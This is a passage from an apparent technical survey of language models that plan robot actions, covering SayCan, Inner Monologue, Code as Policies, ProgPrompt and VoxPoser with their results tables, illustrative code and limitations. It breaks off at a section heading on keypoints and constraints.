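The robot had wheels, one seven-joint arm and a two-fingered gripper. Ahn and colleagues describe 551 skills for it but used only those that were reliable and easy to combine, mainly picking up, putting down and going to a place. They tested it on 101 instructions, with 15 kinds of object and five known locations, in a mock kitchen where it had been trained and in a real office kitchen. Three people rated each plan and each execution, and two had to approve for it to count as a success.

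With PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of the instructions in the mock kitchen and carried out 74%. In the real kitchen, the planning rate fell only slightly, to 81%, but the execution rate fell to 60%. When the team left out the language model and fed whole instructions straight to the program that performed the skills, the program completed none of them.

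The value term raised the share of correct plans from 67% to 84%. It helped most on instructions whose right answer depends on the robot's situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the can may already be in the gripper. On these 11 instructions, the share of correct plans rose from 18% to 64%, which accounts for about 5 of the 17 additional correct plans. Nearly all the other kinds of instruction gained a few each. With PaLM, grounding roughly halved the error rate, from 33% to 16%, which does not fit the claim in the paper's introduction that grounding nearly doubles performance.

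The team also replaced PaLM with FLAN, an older 137-billion-parameter Google model, while keeping the same robot and skills. This was an early attempt to separate the model's contribution from that of the rest of the system.

| Language model | Plans without values | Plans with SayCan | Executions with SayCan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 74% | 84% | 74% |
| FLAN | 43% | 70% | 61% |

Using PaLM instead of FLAN improved the whole robot's results by 13 points, with no change to its motor skills. The surrounding system helped the weaker model more, reducing the difference between the models' plans from 31 points to 14. Some of that reduction may come from having the models score skill labels, because in the first column they wrote freely and the program matched their text to skills afterwards, much as Huang and colleagues had done in January. PaLM and FLAN also differ in size and training, so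 the comparison does not show why PaLM did better.

A better planner could not make up for a weak skill. In a separate test with drawers, SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them, mostly because it did not open or close the drawer far enough. Williams calls producing movements the bigger bottleneck of the period.

### Telling the model what happened

SayCan gave its language model no feedback on whether a skill had worked. If the robot dropped the block on the way to the bowl, the prompt would still list "pick up the red block" as a completed step. The value functions might detect the empty gripper, but they could only lower the scores of some skills and could not prompt the model to try again.

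Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, closed this loop in July by writing the results of each action into the prompt. They used several kinds of feedback:

- **Success detection** adds a line such as "success: no" after a skill.
- **Scene description** lists the visible objects, or the parts of the goal that the robot has already achieved.
- **Answers to questions** let the model ask about the scene or about what the user wants. In these experiments a person answered.

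A small version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, directed a real tabletop arm that stacked blocks and sorted objects. The team added random errors to the arm's movements to make it fail more often. A version that listed the objects only at the start succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating the list after each action raised this to 45%, reporting success or failure alone raised it to 40%, and doing both raised it to 90%. Updated lists revealed blocks that had been hidden at the start, and reports of failure prompted the model to retry a grasp.

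The team then added feedback to SayCan in the kitchen. In some runs people deliberately interfered so that a skill would fail.

| Task | SayCan | With success and object feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects, undisturbed | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Moving objects between places, undisturbed | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, undisturbed | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Moving objects, disturbed | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Moving objects between places, disturbed | 0.0% | 75.0% |
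| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% |
| All runs | 30.8% | 60.4% |

The team spread 120 runs over these tasks and conditions, so each row reflects only a few trials, but feedback helped in every row. The kitchen results also depended on a person to list the objects, although a trained image model judged whether skills had succeeded. One of the object detectors the team tried instead of the person missed 28% of the objects. The language model also sometimes ignored correct descriptions and proposed skills involving objects that were not there.

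Fifty years earlier, Shakey had checked its progress by comparing its model of the world with the conditions its plan depended on. Inner Monologue needed no list of such conditions. In one demonstration, the robot had to put any two blocks in a purple bowl and tried one that was too heavy. Given the hint "the purple block is too heavy", the model proposed finding a lighter block, although none of the examples in its prompt showed this kind of recovery.

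Feedback would help with the mug only if a person or a perception program reported that the bowl was occupied. A list of objects such as "red block, bowl, mug" does not show that the mug is in the bowl. After a failed placement, "success: no" might make the robot try the same placement again.

### Less to write by hand, but no geometry

These planners needed much less hand-written task knowledge than earlier systems. People no longer had to write symbolic operators with preconditions and effects, translate "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into a logical goal, or specify that a sponge is useful for a spill. The model supplied this knowledge from its general training. But unlike symbolic planners, these planners did not guarantee that every step's preconditions would hold.

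People still supplied demonstrations and example dialogues. SayCan's movement policies learned from 68,000 demonstrations, which operators recorded on ten robots over 11 months, and from 12,000 successful attempts by the robots themselves. In a text-only simulation, SayCan planned and correctly ended 10% of tasks with no example dialogues, 64% with one and 88% with all 17.

The mug example shows a weakness in SayCan that better value functions would not fix. In *PaLM-E*, Driess and colleagues (2023) tested SayCan on simulated grasping and stacking problems where another object may have to be moved first. They gave it perfect information about which skills were possible at each moment, but it still solved only 38.7% of one type of problem and 33.3% of the other. They explain that affordances "only constrain what is possible right now", which is too little information for a long plan. The best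 version of their own model, PaLM-E, solved 82.5% and 76.2%, but it had trained on 320 examples of each type.

Skills can also depend on each other geometrically. If a robot has to pull a distant box closer with a hook, it must grasp the hook in a way that leaves enough of it free to reach the box. SayCan judges only whether the hook can be picked up, and almost any grasp will do for that. Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Motion*, instead chose the grasps, positions and distances $a_1,\dots,a_H$ for a whole sequence of skills together, so as to maximise the product of their estimated chances of success,

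$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} p(\text{skill } t \text{ succeeds}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where a learned model predicts each later state $s_t$. A grasp that ruins the pull makes one factor nearly zero, and the planner rejects it before the robot moves. On six tabletop tasks this approach succeeded 82% of the time, while versions of SayCan and Inner Monologue with the same skills managed 13%. On the tasks with long sequences, those two completed between half and four-fifths of the intermediate goals but rarely finished. Inner Monologue did about as well as SayCan, so describing the scene in words was no substitute for checking the geometry.

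All three systems also relied on a fixed list of actions. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers gave these lists too little attention, although a planner can succeed only if it has the right skills at the right level of detail. Once a skill existed, adding it to SayCan required only a label, a value function and an example in the prompt. But if a robot's only placing skill was "put down the mug", the planner could not make it put the mug ten centimetres to the left of the bowl. Later in 2022, Code as Policies let the model calculate such a position by writing a program.

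## How does Code as Policies turn an instruction into a robot program?

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) turns an instruction into a short program. For "move the coke can a bit to the right", the program closes the gripper on the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 metres to one coordinate and moves the gripper there. SayCan, which several of the same researchers had worked on at Google, would need a ready-made skill for that small shift.

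### The prompt

The model was Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. (OpenAI's later agent shell has the same name.) Liang and colleagues did not train it further for robots, so Codex received all its information about the robot in the prompt, which had two parts. *Hints* are mainly import statements, the lines at the top of a Python program that name the functions it can use. One function returns an object's position, and another picks up one object and places it on a second. *Examples* are commands written as comments, each followed by code that carries it out.

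Codex has to infer much of what a function does from its name. For example, the prompt did not explain what `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` returned, but Codex correctly treated the result as the corner coordinates of a rectangle around the object. The team found that bugs in the examples and inconsistent variable names both led to unreliable code.

These prompts could be long. Hugging Face's *tabletop_ui.py*, a copy of the main prompt for a tabletop robot, contains 31 worked examples, including lining up blocks, making a triangle smaller, undoing the last move and refusing a request to cut the bowls in half. The copy also has a bug of the kind the team warned about, in which the code stacks a yellow block although the command mentions a yellow bowl.

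### From a comment to a movement

A new instruction goes through these steps:

1. The software adds the instruction to the end of the prompt as a comment, usually with a list of the objects present.
2. Codex continues the text with code. For robot tasks the team always used the most probable output, and did not sample several programs and choose among them.
3. The software searches the code for functions that do not exist yet. It calls Codex again to write each one, then searches the new function in the same way, until nothing is missing.
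4. It checks that the code contains no import statements, no special names beginning with two underscores and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, which run text as code.
5. Python runs the program, and its function calls operate the object detector and the arm.
6. The software can add the instruction and its code to the prompt, so that the user can later say "undo that".

The third step is *hierarchical code generation*, which lets the model write the outline of a solution first and fill in the details later, as programmers often do. For "stack the blocks in the empty bowl", Codex wrote a program that ended by calling a stacking function that did not exist. Codex then wrote that function in a second call, as a loop that puts each object on the previous one.

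A program can also call the model while it runs. Lecture slides from UT Austin (2023) show a program for "put the red block to the left of the rightmost bowl". It passes the phrase "the rightmost bowl" to a function that calls the language model with a separate prompt for identifying objects. The model then writes another small program, which compares the bowls' coordinates and returns the name of the rightmost one. If there is a bowl, the main program requests a point ten centimetres to its left and places the block there. Otherwise it reports that there are no bowls. The tabletop robot used five prompts, one for the main program and one each for object names, positions, questions and missing functions.

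### The block, the bowl and the mug

Suppose the user asks the robot to put the red block in the bowl, first taking out anything already there. The code below is an illustration in the style of Code as Policies, not Codex output.

```python
# put the red block in the bowl. if anything is in the bowl, take it out first.
for name in get_objs_inside('bowl'):
    target_pos = get_obj_pos('bowl') + np.array([-0.2, 0])
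    put_first_on_second(name, target_pos)
put_first_on_second('red block', 'bowl')
```

No one has written `get_objs_inside`, so a second call to the model has to supply it:

```python
# define function: get_objs_inside(container).
def get_objs_inside(container):
    x1, y1, x2, y2 = get_bbox(container)
    inside = []
    for name in get_obj_names():
        x, y = get_obj_pos(name)
        if name != container and x1 < x < x2 and y1 < y < y2:
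            inside.append(name)
    return inside
```

The second function takes the rectangle around the bowl, as seen from above, and lists every object whose centre lies within it. If the mug is on the list, the first program moves it 20 centimetres to the left of the bowl's centre and then fetches the block. The model supplied the definition of "inside", the order of the steps and the 20-centimetre distance, while the functions for names, positions, rectangles and pick-and-place came from people.

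This replaces the hand-written "bowl empty" precondition of a STRIPS operator, but without a planner's guarantees. The program does not check whether the spot on the left is free, or even on the table. If the block is already in the bowl, the robot will take it out and put it back. The real tabletop arm also had a suction gripper that came straight down on the middle of an object, where an upright mug would have no surface to hold.

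The shorter instruction "put the red block in the bowl" would probably fail altogether. The first example in the tabletop prompt pairs a very similar command with a single pick-and-place call. If Codex followed that pattern, the block would land on the mug.

### What a program can express

SayCan could choose "put down the apple", but it could not represent "put the apple down when you see the orange". A program can do this with a loop that checks the detector until the orange appears. In one example from Code as Policies, Codex wrote a loop that moves a red block to the right in five-centimetre steps while it is to the left of a blue bowl, although the prompt contained no example of such a loop. Variables give the program a simple memory, which the team's kitchen robot used to return to earlier positions.

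Programs can also use existing mathematical software. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, can find the leftmost of several blocks by picking the smallest coordinate. Another library, Shapely, handles two-dimensional shapes. The mobile robot could drive around the convex hull of a group of chairs, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around them. To measure the benefit, Liang and colleagues gave the model 51 questions about choosing objects or positions from a list of coordinates. It got 35% right when answering directly, 58% when reasoning step by step in English and 98% when writing code. The questions supplied every coordinate, so the test did not measure how well a robot would have seen the scene.

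Vague words become numbers in the same way. After a command that moved the robot to the right at a speed of 0.1, the user asked for the same thing "but faster, to the left, and with a banana". Codex doubled the speed, reversed the sign and changed the name of the object to look for. When the prompt included a move of 30 centimetres, Codex turned "a bit to the right" into 10 centimetres. Jacky Liang, the first author, describes a similar command in Last Week in AI's *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, where the example moved an object 10 centimetres and "a little bit" became 5 centimetres. So the meaning of "a bit" depends partly on the examples that people happened to include, whereas a person moving a full cup would also consider how close it is to the edge of the table.

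Codex could even write simple controllers, which adjust a motion continuously. One of them balanced a pole on a simulated cart. If $\theta$ is the angle of the pole and $\dot\theta$ the speed at which it is tipping, the program computes

$$u = k_p\,\theta + k_d\,\dot\theta$$

and pushes the cart to the left if $u$ is negative, otherwise to the right. The constants $k_p$ and $k_d$, called gains, were both 1. The team had to specify in the prompt what the two directions meant and which type of controller to use, and the pole had to start almost upright. Harder problems need gains that someone has tuned by watching the result, which the method did not support.

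### Results from 2022

Code as Policies introduces RoboCodeGen, a benchmark of 37 small programming problems about geometry and control. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs, and the model must write the rest. The score is the percentage of functions that pass human-written tests.

| Model | Everything in one function | Hierarchical generation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 3% | 5% |
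| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 68% | 84% |
| Codex, smaller version | 54% | 57% |
| Codex, larger version | 81% | 95% |

The larger Codex's 14-point gain means it solved five more problems. The weaker models gained little, so breaking a problem into parts seems to help only once a model has some programming ability. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. On RoboEval, a later and different set of robot programming problems, *Robo-Instruct* (2024) lists GPT-4 at 84% and GPT-4.5 at 89%.

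HumanEval is a set of 164 general programming problems that OpenAI researchers had published the year before. Hierarchical generation solved 39.8% of them with one randomly sampled answer each, which the team reported as a record. The same model solved 34.9% without a prompt and 36.6% with two ordinary examples, so some of the improvement came from having examples. When the model gave its most probable answer instead, the setting used for robots, it solved 45.7% without a prompt, 50.6% with ordinary examples and 53.0% with hierarchical generation, which therefore added only 2.4 points to the gain from ordinary examples.

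In the main robot experiment, a simulated arm moved coloured blocks and bowls. The experiment compared Code as Policies with CLIPort, a neural network that learned to pick and place from 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in English instead of code. The English planner could not attempt the tasks that required precise geometry. "Seen" means that a command, or the colours, places and directions in it, could appear in the prompt or in CLIPort's training data. Each figure averages several tasks with 50 trials each.

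| Details of the command | Type of command | Kind of task | CLIPort | English plans | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | Several steps | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Seen | Seen | Geometric | 97.3% | – | 89.3% |
| Unseen | Seen | Several steps | 36.8% | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| Unseen | Seen | Geometric | 0.0% | – | 73.3% |
| Unseen | Unseen | Several steps | 0.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
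| Unseen | Unseen | Geometric | 1.3% | – | 62.0% |

CLIPort did well on geometric tasks it was trained on but failed almost completely on new ones, even though it got a stop signal from the simulator. The performance of Code as Policies dropped much less. But it received object positions from a scripted detector and used a ready-made pick-and-place function, while CLIPort had to work from images. The experiment is therefore good evidence that writing code helps with new combinations of familiar operations, but it provides little evidence about which approach would do better with an unreliable camera.

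Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the new command to put blocks in bowls of a different colour, the English planner succeeded 92% of the time and Code as Policies 60%. Code as Policies successfully turns vague words into numbers in the paper's examples, but its lowest measured score, 38%, was on a task that asked for a block to go "a lot" to one side of a bowl.

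### Three real robots

Liang and colleagues also ran the method on real hardware. For each robot, people wrote a set of functions and prompts.

| Robot | What the program could look up | What it could make the robot do |
|---|---|---|
| Arm at a whiteboard | Names and positions of objects | Draw or erase along a list of points |
| Arm at a table | Names, positions, outlines, colours, visibility | Pick up an object and place it somewhere |
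| Mobile robot in an office kitchen | Names, positions, visibility, named locations, its own position | Drive somewhere, pick up an object, put it down |

All three could also speak. People set the list of object names in advance, so the program could not find a mug that wasn't on the list. They also entered the position of the whiteboard eraser by hand.

In the demonstrations, the whiteboard arm drew a hexagon, a line that cut it in half, and then larger versions of both. The tabletop arm waited until an egg appeared and put it on a green plate. In the kitchen, a user told the mobile robot which bin was for compost and which for recycling, then asked it to put an apple and a can in the right ones. The team did not score these runs, so the videos show what could work but not how often it did. The final version of the paper says that open-ended tasks are hard to evaluate and that there was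 no comparable system. Many failures came from the object detectors, one of which recognised blocks more reliably under the name "square". The long pauses in the videos came mostly from waiting for OpenAI's servers, according to the *Code as Policies* project page.

Some commands closely resembled examples in the prompt. In one demonstration the user says that the bowls represent a volcano, a forest and an ocean, asks for a tower in the forest, and then asks what happens when the volcano erupts over the ocean. In the tabletop prompt's examples, the bowls stand for different biomes, and the code builds a tower in the grasslands and floods a desert with the ocean. Codex had to adapt these examples to new colours and words, but a person had already worked out how to act out such a scene with bowls and blocks.

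### Limits the authors named

Code as Policies is limited by its perception functions and its set of motions. A program can use only what the perception functions return, and in 2022 few vision models could describe a path as "bumpy" or "more C-shaped". Only a handful of the motions' settings can be made adjustable before explaining them overloads the prompt. The model can change where `put_first_on_second` puts an object, but not the angle of the grasp unless someone has made that an input.

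Codex also did poorly on instructions that were much longer or more abstract than the examples. "Build a house with the blocks" would be difficult because no example showed how to build a complicated three-dimensional structure.

Finally, the method assumes that the robot can carry out the instruction, and no one can tell beforehand whether the program will work. The check before execution rejects some kinds of dangerous code but does not simulate the motion. It would accept a loop that keeps moving a block until the block is past the bowl, and that loop would run forever if the gripper never lifted the block. Liang and Zeng (2022), in *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, recommend built-in limits on each motion function, and add that new combinations of permitted motions would need further work to be equally safe.

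### Feedback in the program, feedback to the model

In Code as Policies, the generated program handles sensor feedback itself. A loop that runs until the robot detects an orange checks the detector on each pass, usually without calling the language model again, so it can react much faster than a model that has to produce an answer for every movement. Even when the program does call the model as it runs, for instance to find out which block is now leftmost, the main program stays the same, so it can respond only to events that its conditions cover. If a mug tips over and rolls behind a bowl, a program that checks only for objects inside the bowl will carry on.

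A model that receives an error message or a new description of the scene after its program runs can write a different program. Code as Policies did not give its model this feedback, a limitation Liang acknowledged in 2022. The team had tried using a language model to repair faulty code but dropped the idea because the repairs sometimes failed and sometimes changed what the function did. Later coding agents routinely use feedback to revise their programs, and *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with models that get only one attempt.

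*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) presented a similar idea the same month, but its programs were closer to SayCan's plans, with sequences of named actions and no coordinates. The prompt lists the available actions as imports, then the objects and up to three example programs. Its most distinctive feature is the assertion, a condition the program checks before an action, with a step to take if the check fails. Before grabbing the salmon, the program checks that the robot is near it and otherwise goes to find it. Assertions are much like STRIPS preconditions, except that the language model writes them. In VirtualHome, the method completed 34% of runs with GPT-3 and 40% with Codex, while the step-matching method of Huang, Abbeel and colleagues completed none. Removing the assertions from the examples lowered GPT-3's result to 28%, and removing the explanatory comments as well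 lowered it to 18%. The model might still find an object in a cabinet and not plan to open the door. On a real arm, the team left the assertions out because the robot could not track the state of the table reliably. The method succeeded in seven of nine runs, all built from a single ready-made action that put one object in or on another.

*ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, added a conversation with a person. The researchers gave ChatGPT a list of functions and a description of the task, often without any example code. A person then read the program or tried it in a simulator, described any problem in ordinary English and repeated this until the program was good enough to run. The researchers demonstrated the method on a real drone, a robot arm and several simulated robots, but reported no success rates for these tasks. In one conversation, ChatGPT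 wrote a program to steer a drone around obstacles, and the person pointed out that it did not turn the drone back towards the goal and calculated its steps from the wrong heading. Another error remains uncorrected in the published exchange. The program is supposed to keep turning the drone by 30 degrees while something blocks its way, but it sets the same heading each time, so a drone that is still blocked after the first turn would stay there. In most of the examples ChatGPT received no feedback after the program ran, and the researchers advised against giving such a model full control of a robot. In one experiment ChatGPT chose every movement itself instead of writing a program, more than three years before Astra did so with a paintbrush. At each step it received a written list of visible objects with their distances and angles, and replied with how far to turn and how far to move forward.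 It completed simple navigation tasks in a simulator this way.

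## How does VoxPoser produce motion without ready-made skills?

Code as Policies could change where a robot put a block down, but a person had already written the motion that took it there. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed *VoxPoser* to work without prewritten motions. They saw libraries of ready-made skills as a major bottleneck, because each new skill takes either hand-engineering or a lot of robot data. They also thought a language model couldn't practically write motor commands as text, since an arm needs many numbers many times a second. Instead, the model writes code that marks which parts of the space around the robot are good or bad for the task, and a planner works out the motion from this.

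### The optimisation problem

Suppose the instruction is "pick up the red block, but stay away from the mug". The system first splits an instruction into phases, such as reaching for the block and lifting it. For each phase $\ell_i$ it looks for a trajectory $\tau_i$, a dense series of hand poses with speeds and gripper settings, that solves

$$\min_{\tau_i}\ \big\{F_{\text{task}}(T_i,\ell_i)+F_{\text{control}}(\tau_i)\big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(T_i).$$

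Here $T_i$ describes how the scene, including the robot, changes over time. The task cost $F_{\text{task}}$ is low when those changes fulfil the instruction. The control cost $F_{\text{control}}$ penalises wasted effort or time, and $C$ contains the limits set by the robot's joints and physics.

The difficulty is the task cost. No one has a formula for how well a motion fulfils an arbitrary sentence, and there is too little labelled robot data to learn one. VoxPoser replaces it with a value map $V$ and adds up the scores of the cells that the hand passes through:

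$$F_{\text{task}}\approx-\sum_{j}V(p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the hand's position at step $j$. The map can also guide an object or part of one, such as a drawer handle, in which case $p_j$ is the position of that object.

### From a sentence to a set of grids

The language model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. VoxPoser uses it in this way:

1. One prompt has GPT-4 split the instruction into phases.
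2. A second has it decide which maps a phase needs and describe each map in words.
3. Further prompts, one for each kind of map, have it write the code that fills the grid. (This is the hierarchical code generation of Code as Policies.)
4. The code calls a chain of vision models. One finds a named object in the camera image and draws a box around it, another traces its outline, and a third follows the outline from frame to frame. Depth cameras turn the outline into points in space.
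5. A planner combines the maps and finds a path.
6. The robot moves to the first point on the path, and the planner starts again with the latest camera data, five times a second.

There are five kinds of map, each with 100 cells along every side.

| Map | Content of each cell | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction ("affordance" in the paper) | A score, high where the hand should go | High at the block |
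| Avoidance | A score, high where the hand should not go | High around the mug |
| Rotation | An orientation for the hand | Fingers pointing down at the block |
| Speed | A multiple of the normal speed | Half speed near the mug |
| Gripper | Open or closed | Closed at the block |

The planner uses only the attraction and avoidance maps to find a path, then looks up the orientation, speed and gripper setting at each point along it. The following code illustrates this with functions from the paper's appendix, but it is not GPT-4's output.

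```python
hand = detect('gripper')[0]
block = detect('red block')[0]
mug = detect('mug')[0]

attraction = get_empty_affordance_map()
set_voxel_by_radius(attraction, block['center'], radius_cm=1, value=1)

avoidance = get_empty_avoidance_map()
set_voxel_by_radius(avoidance, mug['center'], radius_cm=10, value=1)

execute(hand, attraction, avoidance)
```

The code marks a small ball around the block and a larger one around the mug. The software then smooths both maps, so attraction falls gradually with distance from the block and avoidance fades out around the mug.

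### A small example with numbers

A flat grid of 15 cells can show how the planner uses the two maps. The hand starts at the left of the near row, the block is at the right, and the mug stands between them. The first number in each cell is the attraction, which falls with straight-line distance from the block. The second is the avoidance, with values invented for this example.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
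|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far row | 0.0 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.4 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.6 / 0 |
| Middle row | 0.1 / 0 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0 |
| Near row | 0.1 / 0 (hand) | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 1 (mug) | 0.8 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 0 (block) |

VoxPoser gives attraction a weight of 2 and avoidance a weight of 1. The value of a cell is therefore twice its attraction minus its avoidance:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
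|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far row | 0.0 | 0.4 | **0.8** | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Middle row | 0.2 | **0.3** | 0.5 | **1.1** | 1.6 |
| Near row | **0.2** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | **2.0** |

The planner uses a greedy search, moving at each step to the neighbouring cell with the highest value, diagonals included. From the start, it moves to the 0.3 in the middle row, then to 0.8 in the far row, 1.1 in the middle row and finally the block at 2.0, so the hand arcs around the mug. With the attraction map alone, the hand would have gone straight through the mug.

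If someone now pushes the mug to the far row, the avoidance numbers move with it, and the best path runs straight along the near row. GPT-4 does not have to write new code. The *VoxPoser* project page explains that the code stays the same throughout a phase, so the system can store it and rerun it on fresh camera data. The robot can then react without waiting for the language model, as it can with a loop in Code as Policies.

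The method resembles potential fields, an older technique in which a goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. A well-known weakness of potential fields is that a robot can get stuck at a position where every neighbouring one scores worse, even though a way around exists. VoxPoser also plans only for the hand, so the maps could steer the hand past the mug while the elbow knocks it over.

A value map also does not solve the problem of the mug in the bowl. GPT-4 must make taking the mug out a separate first phase when it splits up the instruction, and the paper did not study this splitting in detail.

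### Results on a real arm

Huang and colleagues ran ten trials of each of five tasks on a seven-joint arm at a table. They then repeated the trials while applying random forces to the arm, moving objects, or undoing the robot's progress, for instance by pulling open a drawer while the robot was closing it. The baseline was a version of Code as Policies whose primitives moved or rotated the hand, set its speed, and opened or closed the gripper.

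| Task | Primitives | VoxPoser | Primitives, disturbed | VoxPoser, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move above one object, avoid another | 0/10 | 9/10 | 0/10 | 8/10 |
| Set the table for pasta | 7/10 | 9/10 | 0/10 | 7/10 |
| Close a drawer | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 7/10 |
| Open a vitamin bottle | 5/10 | 7/10 | 0/10 | 5/10 |
| Sweep paper into a dustpan | 0/10 | 9/10 | 0/10 | 8/10 |
| Total | 24% | 88% | 0% | 70% |

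The first task resembles the grid example, since the objects included a mug and a wooden block. The instruction always named the object to avoid, so the test did not show whether the system would have avoided an unmentioned mug.

VoxPoser differs from the baseline in both its maps and its constant replanning, and the experiment does not test their effects separately. Replanning probably explains much of the difference in the disturbed runs. The team also withheld a pick-and-place function from the baseline because it would have suited only some tasks. The original Code as Policies robots relied on such functions, so they might have done better than this baseline at setting the table.

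### New instructions in simulation

A larger test used 13 simulated tasks with 2,766 different instructions. Besides the primitives baseline, it included a neural network trained to produce cost maps. As in the Code as Policies experiment, "seen" instructions and details could appear in the prompt or the training data.

| Instruction | Details | Kind of task | Learned cost maps | Primitives | VoxPoser |
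|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | Handling objects | 21.0% | 41.0% | 64.0% |
| Seen | Seen | Spatial constraints | 53.8% | 43.8% | 77.5% |
| Seen | Unseen | Handling objects | 3.0% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Seen | Unseen | Spatial constraints | 3.8% | 25.0% | 58.8% |
| Unseen | Unseen | Handling objects | 0.0% | 17.5% | 65.0% |
| Unseen | Unseen | Spatial constraints | 0.0% | 25.0% | 76.7% |

The learned cost maps failed on new instructions much as CLIPort had in the Code as Policies experiments. VoxPoser's advantage over primitives was largest where a condition applied to part of the path. When the hand had to change speed within a certain distance of an object, and the instruction contained unseen details, VoxPoser succeeded in 95% of runs and the primitives in none. A value map adds little when only the hand's final position matters, and the primitives did better at grasping a block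 at a given speed, succeeding in 70% of runs against VoxPoser's 40%.

These instructions stated the speed or distance outright, such as a quarter of the normal speed, so they did not test whether a model can choose suitable numbers itself. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, used VoxPoser's method with eight small open-weight models to drive a simulated robot through kitchens. They compared runs that differed only in the obstacle, such as a baby in one and a trash bin in the other. The models could tell which obstacles called for more care, but the robot did not consistently slow down or keep farther away from them. It did better when the model chose the distances and speeds in a separate step before writing the program. Larger models may do better, but a model's correct answer to a question about safety is weak evidence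 of how the robot will move.

### Where it failed, and learning to open doors

The team used exact object and physics data from the simulator to sort VoxPoser's errors into errors of perception, errors in predicting how objects move, and errors of specification, such as a wrong map or a wrong setting for a primitive. VoxPoser made fewer specification errors than either baseline. On the real arm, most failures came from perception, because the detector was sensitive to how objects were lying and had trouble with parts such as handles.

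VoxPoser also had difficulty with tasks that involve contact. For most tasks, it plans as if the scene will stay still, then replans to correct the error. But a door with a handle moves only if the robot presses the handle down and then follows the door's arc. VoxPoser's first attempts in simulation rarely succeeded, so Huang and colleagues let the robot practise and trained a small neural network to predict the next observation from the current one and the action.

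Most random actions never touch the handle, so practice of that kind teaches the network little. The team therefore took VoxPoser's failed trajectories and added small random changes to them. The trajectories already brought the hand to roughly the right place, and practice around them was much more efficient:

| Task | First attempt | Practice without VoxPoser's trajectories | Practice with them | Time with them |
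|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 6.7% | 58.3% | 88.3% | 142 seconds |
| Window | 3.3% | 36.7% | 80.0% | 137 seconds |
| Fridge | 18.3% | 70.0% | 91.7% | 71 seconds |

Without the trajectories, practice exceeded the 12-hour limit on every task. GPT-4 supplied a rough idea of what to try, such as pressing the handle before pulling, and the robot learned the details of contact from its own experience. A robot that had learned to open one door might not be able to open others, and the paper lists a general model of contact among the things still missing.

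### What people still supplied

VoxPoser needed no demonstrations and no separate skill for opening a bottle or setting a table. But people still provided:

- the functions that find objects, fill the grids, convert centimetres into cells and start the planner;
- eight prompts for the real robot, most of them with between 5 and 20 worked examples for each job;
- the five kinds of map, the way the software smooths them, and the weights of 2 and 1;
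- the planner, the robot's controller, and two depth cameras with known positions;
- a ready-made pushing motion, for tasks in which the map guided an object instead of the hand.

VoxPoser did use a ready-made skill for pushing. The planner chose the point of contact, the direction and the distance, and a pre-written primitive carried out the push. To predict the result, the planner assumed that the object moves as far as the hand pushes it. Huang and colleagues note that a planner could also choose the hand's movements during a push, but would need more time.

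The team also filmed the robot doing things nobody had specifically programmed. When asked to open a drawer halfway, it opened the drawer fully, measured how far the handle had travelled, and closed it to the midpoint. To find the heavier of two blocks, it pushed both down a ramp and chose the one that slid farther. The physics of the second plan is wrong, since without friction both blocks would travel equally far.

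### Rewards instead of grids

A month before VoxPoser, a team at Google DeepMind had also placed the language model one step away from the motion. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 set the terms of a reward, and a planner found movements that increased it. The reward for a state $s$ and action $a$ has the form

$$R(s,a)=-\sum_i w_i\,n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

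Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target $\psi_i$, the function $n_i$ turns that difference into a penalty, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much the penalty counts. If a four-legged robot has to raise its body, for instance, $r_i$ can be its current height minus the desired height. People wrote the terms, and GPT-4 chose the targets and weights.

GPT-4 first completed a template describing the motion in English, then translated the description into code. Without the description, it often wrote code that rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. The planner tested movements in a physics simulator and kept replanning, so a user could watch the result and ask for changes. In one demonstration, it took four instructions to make the four-legged robot stand up and moonwalk.

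The method reliably solved 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a version of Code as Policies with a few basic primitives. The tasks used the four-legged robot and an arm with a five-fingered hand. The arm and hand have 27 joints in all, and it would be hard to write a controller for them by hand. The planner needs a simulated copy of the scene, and each type of robot needs its own template. Yu and colleagues also demonstrated pushing and grasping on a real arm, but they had to add a reward term for slow, steady movement because the planner found manoeuvres in simulation that real hardware could not perform.

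### Keypoints and constraints

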